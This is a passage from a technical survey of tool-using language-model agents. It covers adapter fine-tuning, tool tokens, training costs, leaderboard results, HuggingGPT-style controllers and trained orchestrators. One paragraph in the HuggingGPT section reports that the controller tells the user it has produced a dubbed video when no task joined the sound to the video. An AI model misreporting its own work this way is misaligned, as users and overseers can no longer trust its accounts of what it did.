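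Training also made the models worse at other things. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. With a smaller adapter, Gemma's accuracy still fell to 69%. Developers can switch an adapter off for unrelated requests, but then they need a way to identify those requests. Training all of a model's weights may cause it to lose even more. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) reports that adapters consistently outperformed full fine-tuning on tool calls, and suggests that they preserve more of what the model already knew.

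### Adding tools to the vocabulary

ToolkenGPT, a method from 2023, trains far fewer weights. It adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each tool and trains only the numbers that represent that token, leaving all the original weights fixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, write the probabilities for the next token as

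P = softmax([W_v ; W_τ] · h)

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. W_v has one row for every ordinary token, and W_τ has one row for every tool. Multiplying each row by h gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The weights therefore determine when the model calls each tool. If the model produces a tool's token, software pauses generation, and the model writes the arguments by following demonstrations in the prompt.

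Li and colleagues start each tool's row from the average of the rows for the words in its name, and penalize large departures from that average during training. A token for `add` therefore starts with the model's existing representation of the word "add". In the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2, each tool needs only 5,120 new weights, compared with millions in ParaTool.

This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2. The prompted version used ReAct for mathematics and plain demonstrations for household plans.

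| | School math with large numbers | One-step math | Multi-step math | Household plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.2 | 38 | 17.6 | 34 |
| ToolkenGPT | 47.9 | 60 | 14.7 | 76 |
| Li and colleagues | 54.2 | 65 | 16.2 | 78 |

Learned tokens helped greatly with household plans, where the model chose among 58 actions and objects. In school math, which needs only four operations, ReAct beat ToolkenGPT and came close to the newer method. In multi-step math, ReAct and the newer method differed by about one question.

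Li and colleagues also report that learned tokens beat prompting in a test with up to 234 database lookups. But the test used LLaMA-2, which had a small context window, so the prompt described each lookup as briefly as possible, preferably in a single word. Current models could read full descriptions of all 234, and the test doesn't show how well prompting would work with full descriptions.

### When training pays for itself

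If training costs C dollars, saves s input tokens per request, and each input token costs p dollars, it pays for itself after

N = C / (s × p)

requests. Shemla and colleagues' method saves 2,272 tokens per request. At an illustrative $100 for training and $1 per million input tokens, each request saves about 0.23 cents, and training pays for itself after about 44,000 requests.

With cached descriptions at a tenth of the normal price, the figure rises to about 440,000. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as the cost of training:

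| Cost of training | Requests needed, full price | Requests needed, descriptions cached |
|---|---|---|
| $3.67, for computation alone | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| $100 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| $2,500, for five days of a developer's work | 1.1 million | 11 million |

The first row is Shemla and colleagues' own cost for one training run of Gemma, which took 56 minutes on a processor rented at $3.93 an hour. The last row applies Xu and colleagues' estimate of one day per service to the five servers that offer the 23 tools, at an assumed $500 a day. Having a language model write most of the examples, as Shemla and colleagues did, should cost much less.

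In the $100 example, an agent that sends its prompt ten times per task would break even after about 4,400 tasks. If changes to the tools force the developer to retrain the model every month, the developer would need 44,000 requests each month to cover the cost. A larger tool catalog saves more per request but takes more examples and training.

The formula assumes that the trained model costs no more per token to run, and it leaves out the value of accuracy. Training could be worthwhile even if it saves no money, provided it prevents expensive mistakes. It could also be a bad choice despite the savings if the model has to handle other kinds of requests.

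### Small trained models on the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard seems the natural place to compare small specialized models with large general ones. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes how the leaderboard grew from checking single calls into a test of agents. In its original tests, software compares the syntax trees of calls, as in Gorilla's evaluation. Later versions added live requests and then conversations of several turns, in which the right call can depend on what happened earlier. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excel at single-turn calls but still struggle with memory and long tasks.

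In 2024, when a small model trained on APIGen's data ranked ahead of GPT-4o, the leaderboard had no conversations of several turns. On the current version 4, small models are still strong on single-turn requests. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, report that Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% on the non-live ones before any further training. Conversations are much harder for small models, as these scores from papers published in 2026 show:

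| Multi-turn requests, version 4 (% correct) | As released | After further tool training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.4 | – |

The first two rows come from *PROOF-Gen* (2026), the third from Kovalenko and Redchych, and the last is an average of four category scores in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026). The tests were not identical, but the gap is large. Qwen3-32B, a general model, scored about 20 points higher than specially trained models an eighth of its size.

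The gains from training were also narrow. In *PROOF-Gen*, Qwen improved from 11.7% to 31.7% on requests for which a necessary function was missing, but got slightly or clearly worse on the other three kinds of request.

Kovalenko and Redchych saw a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tools. Their adapter raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99% on simulated office tools, and from 74% to 83% on a shopping service absent from the training data. On the leaderboard, an early version lowered accuracy on non-live requests from 88.0% to 31.4%, because the public datasets in its training data contained many replies that declined to call a tool. Filtering out these replies brought accuracy back up to 84.8%, and a later version raised the overall average from 68.7% to 70.0%.

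Recent scores for the largest models can't be added to the same ranking, because researchers use different parts of the leaderboard and different ways of scoring. *PluginEval* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large general model, an accuracy of 73.7% on BFCL, but this doesn't measure the same thing as the 70.0% for Kovalenko and Redchych's small model. Scores also depend on the mix of easy and hard requests. On *PluginEval*'s own test, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 68.2%, and a different mix raised its accuracy to 83.4%. Grading adds uncertainty too. Patel and colleagues cite an audit in which the language model that grades some version 4 answers disagreed with people 20% of the time.

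The way tools are presented can also change the result. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that the leaderboard can put tool descriptions in the prompt as ordinary text or have software convert them into the format the model learned in training. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that models, especially small ones that reason before answering, chose tools more accurately from ordinary instructions, even though the trained format should have an advantage.

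Specializing a model in another subject can almost erase its ability to use tools. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* describes a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers had trained heavily to prove theorems. It scored 10.75% on simple Python calls, compared with 95.75% for the original. Training on just 100 examples of tool use in theorem proving brought the score back to 93.5%. But on the basic multi-turn requests, the same 100 examples raised the score only from 0 to 17.5%, compared with 63.5% for the original. With training on 120,000 examples, the multi-turn score was 2%.

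## HuggingGPT: a controller that assigns work to other models

In March 2023, ChatGPT could still read and write only text. HuggingGPT made it the controller of other models, called executors, that could handle images, sound and video. The executors came from HuggingFace, the hub that also supplied most of Gorilla's APIs, and covered 24 types of task, such as detecting objects, transcribing speech and generating video. No model needed further training. Developers had already described most models on the hub, and Shen and colleagues used these descriptions to tell the controller what each executor could do.

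### The four stages

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | The request, the earlier conversation, the list of task types and some demonstrations | A list of tasks |
| Model selection | The request, one planned task and descriptions of candidate models | The name of one model, with a reason |
| Execution | The chosen model and the task's arguments | Text, labels or a file |
| Response | The request, the plan, the chosen models and all the results | An answer for the user |

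ChatGPT plans the tasks, selects the models and writes the response, while ordinary software runs the chosen models. Like Chameleon's planner, ChatGPT writes the whole plan before any of those models run.

The plan gives each task's type (`task`), number (`id`), dependencies (`dep`, or −1 if there are none) and arguments (`args`). In one of the demonstrations in the controller's prompt, the user wants to detect the pose of a person in the image `e3.jpg` and generate a new image with the same pose from the words "a girl reading a book". The plan has two tasks:

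| `task` | `id` | `dep` | `args` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pose-detection` | 0 | −1 | image: `e3.jpg` |
| `pose-text-to-image` | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: `<resource>-0` |

The placeholder `<resource>-0` stands for the output of task 0. HuggingGPT would carry out the plan as follows:

1. The controller picks a pose-detection model for task 0 and an image generator for task 1.
2. Task 0 has no dependencies, so software runs it at once. The pose detector reads `e3.jpg` and returns an image of the pose.
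3. Software replaces `<resource>-0` with the location of that image.
4. The image generator receives the pose and the text, and produces a picture of a girl reading in that position.
5. The controller reads a record of all this and writes the answer.

One executor passes the pose to the other as a file, so the controller never has to describe it in words. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. In a longer version of this example, the user also wants a spoken description of the image, so HuggingGPT plans six tasks, adding object detection, image classification, captioning and text-to-speech.

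The controller can write a wrong response even when every executor completes its task correctly. In another example from the paper, a user asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. The controller plans one task to generate the video and another to turn the title into speech, and these produce two separate files. HuggingGPT has no task type for joining sound to video, but the controller still writes that it has combined the two into a dubbed video.

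### Choosing an executor by downloads

HuggingFace has too many models to describe in one prompt, so HuggingGPT's software keeps only the models for the planned type of task, ranks them by number of downloads, and shows the controller the descriptions of the top few. The controller picks one and gives a reason. In one example, the reason includes the fact that the chosen object detector had the most downloads.

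With this method, a new model can become available as soon as it is on the hub. But the controller can't choose a model that the ranking has left out, however well it suits the request. Shen and colleagues suggest that downloads reflect quality to some extent. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested this on the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between the models' download and performance rankings was at most 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

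One of the 500, a German-language model, ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on the easier examples in a set of tweets. The tweets were in English, which probably explains its poor performance. HuggingGPT's filter would let such a model through because the filter selects models by type of task, not by language. The controller could still reject the model if the model's description mentioned German.

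But model descriptions are often poor. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and that about 88% of developers overstated their model's performance. FLAN-T5, one of HuggingGPT's candidates, is described as "just better at everything" than an earlier model, which gives little help in choosing it for a particular job.

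Ranking by downloads may at least favor models with fuller descriptions. In the sentiment study, well-documented models tended to be popular. *Learning From the Best* (2026), an analysis of 66,909 HuggingFace models, also links popularity to documentation. The popular models it checked by hand usually had long descriptions with sample code.

### Two other ways to control vision models

*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, March 2023) also connected a language model to vision models without further training. It put information about the vision models in ChatGPT's prompt, and users could send an image and ask for changes that required several models and steps. HuggingGPT handled more types of media and chose its models from a public hub.

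*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write a Python program that calls vision models as functions. The program can do arithmetic on the results or branch based on them. HuggingGPT's plan is only a list of tasks, so an executor has to do any arithmetic or branching.

### How often the plans were right

Shen and colleagues first tested planning on 3,497 requests for which GPT-4 had written the reference plans, so the scores measured agreement with GPT-4. For a more reliable test, experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests. Of these plans, 24 are sequences, in which each task follows the one before, and 22 are graphs, in which a task can depend on several others or provide input to several others. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

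| | Sequences | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 0 | 4.17 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 7.45 | 10.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18 | 20.83 |
| GPT-4 | 41.36 | 58.33 |

The ranking of the models is clear, but the scores are imprecise because the result on a single request changes a score by more than four points. The two columns may also not be comparable. More than one graph can be a good plan for the same request, so Shen and colleagues describe using GPT-4 to judge whether graphs were correct. If they used this method for these scores, GPT-4 graded its own plans.

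These tests scored the types of task in a plan but not their arguments, so a plan could count as correct even if it used the wrong file. Such a mistake appears in a conversation that Shen and colleagues present as evidence that HuggingGPT can keep track of what a user refers to. The user asks for an image that shows only the edges in `example.jpg`, and HuggingGPT saves it under a new name. The user then asks for a picture of a zoo based on the edge image. The new plan has the right type of task but uses the original photo instead.

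Adding demonstrations to the prompt improved planning slightly, with little further gain beyond four. Including more types of task in the demonstrations helped more, especially for GPT-3.5, the weaker model. When the demonstrations covered ten types instead of two, GPT-3.5's F1 score on sequences rose from 32.15% to 47.03%, while GPT-4's rose from 55.13% to 60.80%.

### Where requests failed

Shen and colleagues also had three experts evaluate each stage on 130 requests, each written to require three to five tasks. The experts judged whether the plan and the chosen models could run, whether they made sense for the request, and whether the final result satisfied it. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the results were:

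| | Could run | Made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 91.22% | 78.47% |
| Choice of models | 93.89% | 84.29% |

In the end, 63.08% of the requests succeeded, or 82 out of 130. If problems with plans and problems with models occur independently, multiplying the rates gives the share of requests that get through both stages:

0.9122 × 0.9389 = 0.856 (could run)

0.7847 × 0.8429 = 0.661 (made sense)

The success rate is far below the first product and close to the second, so many of the failed requests probably had a plan and models that ran but did not suit the request.

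Execution and the response may account for more or less than the remaining three points, because the stages may not be independent. A request that is hard to plan may also be one for which it is hard to choose a model. Depending on how much the problems overlapped, anywhere from 62.8% to 78.5% of requests could have had both a sensible plan and sensible models, so the later stages could have lowered the success rate by anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 points. A request could also succeed despite an odd plan, which would make the losses in the later stages look smaller than they were.

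The paper also doesn't say whether the rates for model choice count whole requests or single models. If each model had an independent 84.29% chance of being a sensible choice, a request with four tasks would get four sensible models only 50.5% of the time. Multiplying that by the rate for plans would give a success rate of 39.6%, well below the actual one. Either the rates refer to whole requests, or bad choices tend to occur together, or many requests succeed despite a bad choice.

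With a weaker controller, more requests failed after planning. The 13-billion-weight Vicuna wrote sensible plans for 58.41% of the requests but succeeded on only 15.64%. Shen and colleagues give no figures for how well it chose models, so their results don't show which later stage caused the failures.

The experts judged plans much more generously than they were scored in the test on 46 requests, where GPT-3.5 got only about a fifth right. The two evaluations used different requests and different standards. An expert can accept any reasonable plan, but good plans are marked wrong in the test if they differ from the reference plan.

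### TaskBench: testing links and arguments

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, addressed two weaknesses of the earlier planning tests with more requests, 17,331 in total, and scores for arguments. To build the test, they worked backwards from a plan to a request:

1. They drew a graph of the available tools. For HuggingFace and multimedia tools, it links two tools if one can use the other's output. A captioning model, for example, can supply text to a speech generator.
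2. Software picked a small part of the graph, containing one tool, a sequence or a more complex arrangement.
3. GPT-4 wrote a request that would need exactly those tools and links, and filled in the arguments.
4. Automatic checks removed examples that didn't match the chosen part of the graph, and people reviewed the requests.

The table shows GPT-4's F1 scores, in percent. A link counts only if the tools at both ends are right, and an argument only if both its name and its value are right.

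| | Number of tools | Tools | Links | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace models | 23 | 81.54 | 54.70 | 60.86 |
| Multimedia tools | 40 | 90.90 | 69.27 | 72.31 |
| Everyday services | 40 | 96.91 | 80.53 | 71.14 |

GPT-4 was much better at choosing tools than at connecting them or filling in their arguments, a difference that HuggingGPT's original planning scores would not have shown. Part of the gap between tools and links arises because a link is correct only if both of its tools are. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got each HuggingFace tool right about 82% of the time would get both ends of a link right only about 66% of the time. GPT-4's link score was lower than that, so it also connected correct tools in the wrong way. GPT-4 may have had an advantage over the other models tested because it wrote the requests.

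Researchers still use TaskBench. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, counted a plan as correct only if all its tools and links matched the reference. GPT-4o and the much newer Qwen3-235B each planned 34.2% of the HuggingFace requests correctly. GPT-4o's score fell to 31.2% when it reviewed and revised its own plans. Its score rose to 43.8% when a separately trained neural network flagged suspicious tools and links.

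An exact match may be too strict a standard. For everyday services, GPT-4o's review of its own plans lowered exact matches from 72.8% to 48.2%, but its F1 score for tools barely changed. The review mostly changed the links between services, which only show the order of use. The tool graph allows any service to follow any other, so some of the revised plans may have been just as good. The neural network trained on reference plans from the same dataset, and part of its benefit may come from learning the order those plans usually follow.

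TaskBench's original plans also contain no loops, such as repeatedly checking and correcting a result until it passes. HuggingGPT's format can't express a loop because each task waits for the tasks it depends on, so two tasks that depend on each other would never start. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended TaskBench with requests that need loops.

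### Which limits have eased since 2023

Shen and colleagues list four limits of HuggingGPT: the plan may be poor, repeated calls to the controller take time, the prompt can hold only a limited number of model descriptions, and the controller's output sometimes doesn't follow the required format.

**Planning** has improved a great deal. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, asked models to write a complete plan in one go, as HuggingGPT does. Another language model judged 19.5% of GPT-4o's plans correct, compared with 74.5% of GPT-5's. But on a smaller set of tasks, adding two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it planned only the next few steps and could read the results so far, the same kind of change lowered its score only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A controller that plans everything in advance has more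 opportunities to pick a wrong tool and can't correct the choice later.

**Prompt length** is now less of a problem. The longest context window Shen and colleagues mention is 32,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 accepts up to a million. But HuggingFace had more than 930,000 models by September 2024, which would leave about one token for each. A system like HuggingGPT still has to narrow the list of models before including it in the controller's prompt.

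To prevent format errors, HuggingGPT turned off randomness in the controller's output and made curly brackets slightly more likely, since every plan needs them. OpenAI's strict mode has since made this easier by guaranteeing the format, but the plan itself can still be bad.

**Delay** is harder to remove because it comes from the design. For a plan with six tasks, HuggingGPT calls the controller once to make the plan, up to six times to choose models and once to write the response. The executors' running time adds to the delay. Faster models shorten each call but don't reduce the number of calls.

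For many requests, the best way to avoid the delay is to use a single model that handles several media. When a user asked for a detailed description of a photo, HuggingGPT planned five tasks, including captioning, object detection and segmentation, and the controller assembled the description from their results. A model that can read images can write the description in one step. *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration* (2025) cites GPT-4o to show that one assistant can both understand and produce several media. *M* (2026) describes BAGEL, which understands, generates and edits images, and Qwen3-Omni, which accepts several media and replies in text or speech.

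Executors are still necessary despite these models. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026) notes that work with audio, video, 3D objects and professional documents still depends on external tools and orchestration. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 900 pages from children's books. Given one page and a description of the next, each system had to write the next page's text, illustrate it and speak a line of dialogue. In the orchestrated systems, a controller wrote the text and gave instructions to separate image and speech models.

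Orchestrated systems with a large controller, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, had the highest overall scores and were the most reliable. Even systems whose controller had only 4 billion weights did better than most of the single models, which often left out the text, the picture or the speech. But Hyeon and colleagues tested only four models that could produce all three themselves, and none came from OpenAI or Google, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest single models would do.

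Illustrations were the weakest part, particularly their consistency from page to page. If an image generator receives only a written prompt, how consistent a character looks depends on how well the controller describes it. Some of the systems used a generator that also accepts the previous picture, much as HuggingGPT passes the detected pose directly from one executor to the next.

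## Training the controller, and when a controller helps

A controller guided only by its prompt, like HuggingGPT's, can choose badly when its executors differ in strength and price. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gave two models 300 difficult questions and four models to call, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 called either itself or the smaller GPT-5 mini in 98%. Su and colleagues therefore trained a controller to make these choices.

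### How ToolOrchestra trains a small controller

The controller, Orchestrator-8B, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. It works in a ReAct loop of up to 50 rounds. In each round it can call either an ordinary tool, such as web search or a Python interpreter, or another language model, using the same format for both. To describe a model to the controller, the researchers had that model attempt ten training tasks and had another language model write up its strengths and weaknesses. According to its description, Qwen3-32B is strong in biology but sometimes gets the arguments of a function call wrong.

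Training uses GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. Each group of rollouts gets its rewards as follows:

1. The controller receives a task, a random selection of tools, and in some cases a statement of what the user prefers. Prices vary between tasks, so the controller can't simply memorize which model is cheap.
2. For each rollout, software records whether the answer was right, what the rollout cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool.
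3. Software rescales each of these numbers to run from 0 (the lowest in the group) to 1 (the highest). Cost and time count as negative numbers, so the cheapest and fastest rollouts get a 1.

For a correct rollout, the reward is

R = p₁m₁ + … + pₙmₙ + p₍correct₎·o + p₍cost₎·c + p₍time₎·t

and for an incorrect one it is zero. Here m₁ to mₙ are the rescaled numbers of calls to each tool, o stands for correctness, and c and t for cost and time. Each p is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the user cares.

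Suppose a user cares about correctness, low cost and keeping searches on a local server, with a weight of 1 for each and 0 for everything else. These three rollouts are invented:

| Correct | Cost (cents) | Local searches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 21 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| yes | 6 | 2 | 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 |
| no | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The cheapest rollout gets no reward because its answer was wrong. A weakness of the formula is that a correct rollout gets more reward for calling a preferred tool more often, whether or not the calls were useful. Only the weights on cost and time discourage this.

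The training tasks came from a public dataset, GeneralThought-430K, and a new one, ToolScale, with 4,063 tasks in ten fields such as railways and medicine. For each ToolScale field, a language model generated a database and tools for using it, then wrote tasks with the correct tool calls. Another model made the tasks harder. Su and colleagues discarded a task if its supposedly correct calls produced an error, if language models failed it in all eight attempts, or if it needed no action. A rollout solves a ToolScale task only if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the user the required information.

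### How much the larger models contribute

Su and colleagues tested the controller on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard academic questions, FRAMES has questions that each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench has the simulated customer-service conversations mentioned earlier. In the table, "basic tools" are search, Python and functions for particular fields, and the cost is an average over HLE and FRAMES.

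| | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

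The first three rows separate the effects of the called models and of training. On HLE, access to other models added 25.9 points and training added 6.5, so about 80% of the improvement came from the called models. The share is similar on the other two benchmarks. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average number of GPT-5 calls per task from six to 1.6 and increased its use of GPT-5 mini and local search. These counts are only a rough guide to what each model contributed. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) found that the models a controller calls most often can have little influence on its decisions.

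GPT-5 did much worse as a controller than on its own, because it delegated most of the work to GPT-5 mini. Adding executors can therefore worsen a strong model's results if it hasn't been trained to choose among them.

The controller's lead over GPT-5 alone is small on HLE and uncertain on τ²-Bench, where OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, above the controller's 80.2%. Su and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's score. The controller cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with basic tools, which is a much clearer advantage.

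The researchers also replaced the models the controller could call with ones not used in its training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. The controller's score on FRAMES hardly changed, at 73.8%, but its scores fell to 22.0% on HLE and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, and the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than the six untrained controllers given the same models, the best of which scored 17.8% on HLE. Its learned ability to choose between models carried over to new ones, but its scores depended heavily on which models it could call.

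### Training on branching attempts

ToolOrchestra gives a single reward for a whole rollout, which makes it hard to judge any one decision in it. *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by branching. It trains only the controller, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and leaves the executors unchanged.

The controller first sets a milestone, an intermediate goal that it can check. It then writes a plan for that milestone alone, divides the plan into parts and assigns an executor to each. Software runs independent parts at the same time. The controller reads the combined result and either sets another milestone or answers.

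In training, the controller first makes several complete attempts. Software picks a milestone or plan in one of them, keeps everything before it, and has the controller make that decision again and continue to the end. Both branches share the same earlier steps, so any difference in outcome must come from the new decision or from chance in later steps. To reduce the effect of chance, the software runs several continuations from each decision where possible.

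Each decision receives three rewards. One compares the cost of what followed with the cost of the alternatives, and one checks that the plan is valid and runs. The third measures success and takes into account how many continuations there were. If k of n continuations succeeded, it is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts:

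R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, four in four give 0.996, and no successes always give 0.5. Two successes in four give 0.92, more than one in one, because there is more evidence that the decision can work.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the executors use GPT-5 mini. ALFWorld is the household game from the ReAct experiments, WebShop simulates online shopping, and GAIA tests general assistants on questions that take several steps and require searching and using files.

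| | ReAct | Best rival controller | E3-Orch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| ALFWorld | 87.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| WebShop | 77.2 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| GAIA | 29.1 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
| HLE | 16.8 | 24.1 | 26.2 |

The best rivals were also trained controllers, and E3-Orch's lead over them was small. On GAIA, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 executors with GPT-5 mini raised E3-Orch's score from 20.5% to 45.7%, so here too the executors mattered more than which good controller was used. ReAct had the same tools but no training, while E3-Orch was trained on tasks from ALFWorld and WebShop.

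Branching seems to improve accuracy. In a version trained on separate complete attempts instead, the average score on GAIA and HLE with the Qwen2.5 executors fell from 14.2% to 10.0%. Removing the cost reward had less effect on accuracy but raised token use by 24% to 82%. These token counts include the executors' output but not the controller's, so they understate the cost of running the system.

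### Learning by imitation or from a better prompt

A controller can also improve without reinforcement learning. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with only two actions, delegate and finish. To delegate, it writes an instruction, selects the relevant parts of what has happened so far, and picks a set of tools and a model. Software uses these four choices to create an executor, which works on its part of the task and reports back.

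Ruan and colleagues improved the controller in two ways. First, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash delegating tasks. Second, they kept the weights fixed and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the controller's instructions. In each of five rounds, Claude read six attempts, with their results and costs, and proposed changes. The table shows the results on GAIA.

| Controller | Executors | Correct (%) | Cost per task |
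|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, original instructions | several models | 72.1 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, rewritten instructions | several models | 75.2 | $0.57 |

Imitation and rewriting both improved the controller, but the results don't show which is better because the controllers and executors differ. The gain from rewriting is also small, at five of 165 tasks. Cost fell after rewriting but rose after imitation, when the controller made 56% more attempts per task. This is probably because Claude saw what each attempt cost, whereas the examples used for imitation didn't include costs.

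### Planning everything first or one call at a time

HuggingGPT and Chameleon plan a whole task in advance, ReAct chooses one call at a time, and E3-Orch plans one milestone at a time. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared planning the whole task with choosing one call at a time, using the same tasks and tools for both. They collected 650 automated company procedures and created 3,220 cases to run through them, with different inputs and occasional tool failures. The 64 tools, which covered services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, were simulated so that mistakes did no damage.

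In the first method, the model writes a complete program for a procedure before seeing any case. The program can contain branches, loops and error handling, so, unlike HuggingGPT's plans, it can respond to results. Software then runs the program on every case without calling the model again. In the second method, the model handles each case separately in a ReAct loop.

Half of the main score is for following the procedure, using the right tools in the right order with the right arguments. The other half is for making the right changes in the simulated services. A stricter score counts a case as a success only if both the changes and the final output are correct.

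| | Main score: plan first | Main score: step by step | Strict score: plan first | Strict score: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 | 10.3 | 29.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 8.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking | 59.9 | 68.4 | 32.3 | 55.3 |

Every model was more accurate when working step by step than when planning in advance. Liu, Huang and colleagues emphasize that this gap shrank by 79% on the main score, from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with thinking. On the strict score, however, it shrank only from 25.7 points to 23.0 for the same two models. The recent GLM-5.2 has a larger gap than GPT-3.5 on both scores. Planning in advance has therefore improved a great deal in the best models but has not generally caught up.

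Planning first takes far fewer calls to the model. With thinking, Claude Opus 5 needed 650 calls, one per procedure, compared with 11,964 when it worked step by step. The saving in written tokens was much smaller, because a complete program is long. Claude wrote about 1,407 tokens per program, compared with 403 per case when it worked step by step, so a program saves tokens only from the fourth case onward. A company that runs a procedure thousands of times would avoid nearly all the later calls. For a one-off request, planning first may not reduce the number of tokens written.

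When models wrote a program in advance, many of the programs failed before they did anything useful. Averaged over 31 models, 70.7% of cases planned in advance produced no run that software could score, compared with 0.5% of cases worked step by step. A program might give an argument the wrong type or refer to a result that no earlier step produces, and software can find such errors before the program runs. A model that works step by step can copy a value from a result it has just read, while a planner must specify in advance where the value will be.

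Liu, Huang and colleagues let the models replan. Software ran each program, showed the model what happened, and had it write a new version, up to three times. The main score rose by an average of 6.2 points over eight models, and by almost as much on cases that had not supplied any feedback. For three of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment without running the programs, showing the models only the errors that a checker had found in the program's text. This recovered 75.5% of the gain from replanning, or 4.0 of 5.3 points.

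Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without letting a faulty program call a real service. But 75.5% is a share of a small gain. These three models scored about 33 points lower when they planned first than when they worked step by step, and the checker's messages closed only about an eighth of that gap. The share also ranged from 50% to 86% across models.

**Training on complete plans.** The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 3,000 other procedures, each paired with a correct program, before training them further with reinforcement learning.

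| Main score when planning first | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.3 | 17.9 | 21.7 |

Imitation helped all five models. Reinforcement learning then improved three and slightly hurt two, and on the strict score it helped only two. The reward may partly explain this, because software compared each program with the reference program and never ran it. A program that did the same job in a different way lost points, so the models mostly learned what they had already learned from imitation. Even after training, Qwen3.8-27B scored 11 points lower than the untrained version did when working step by step.

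### One model or several on the same budget

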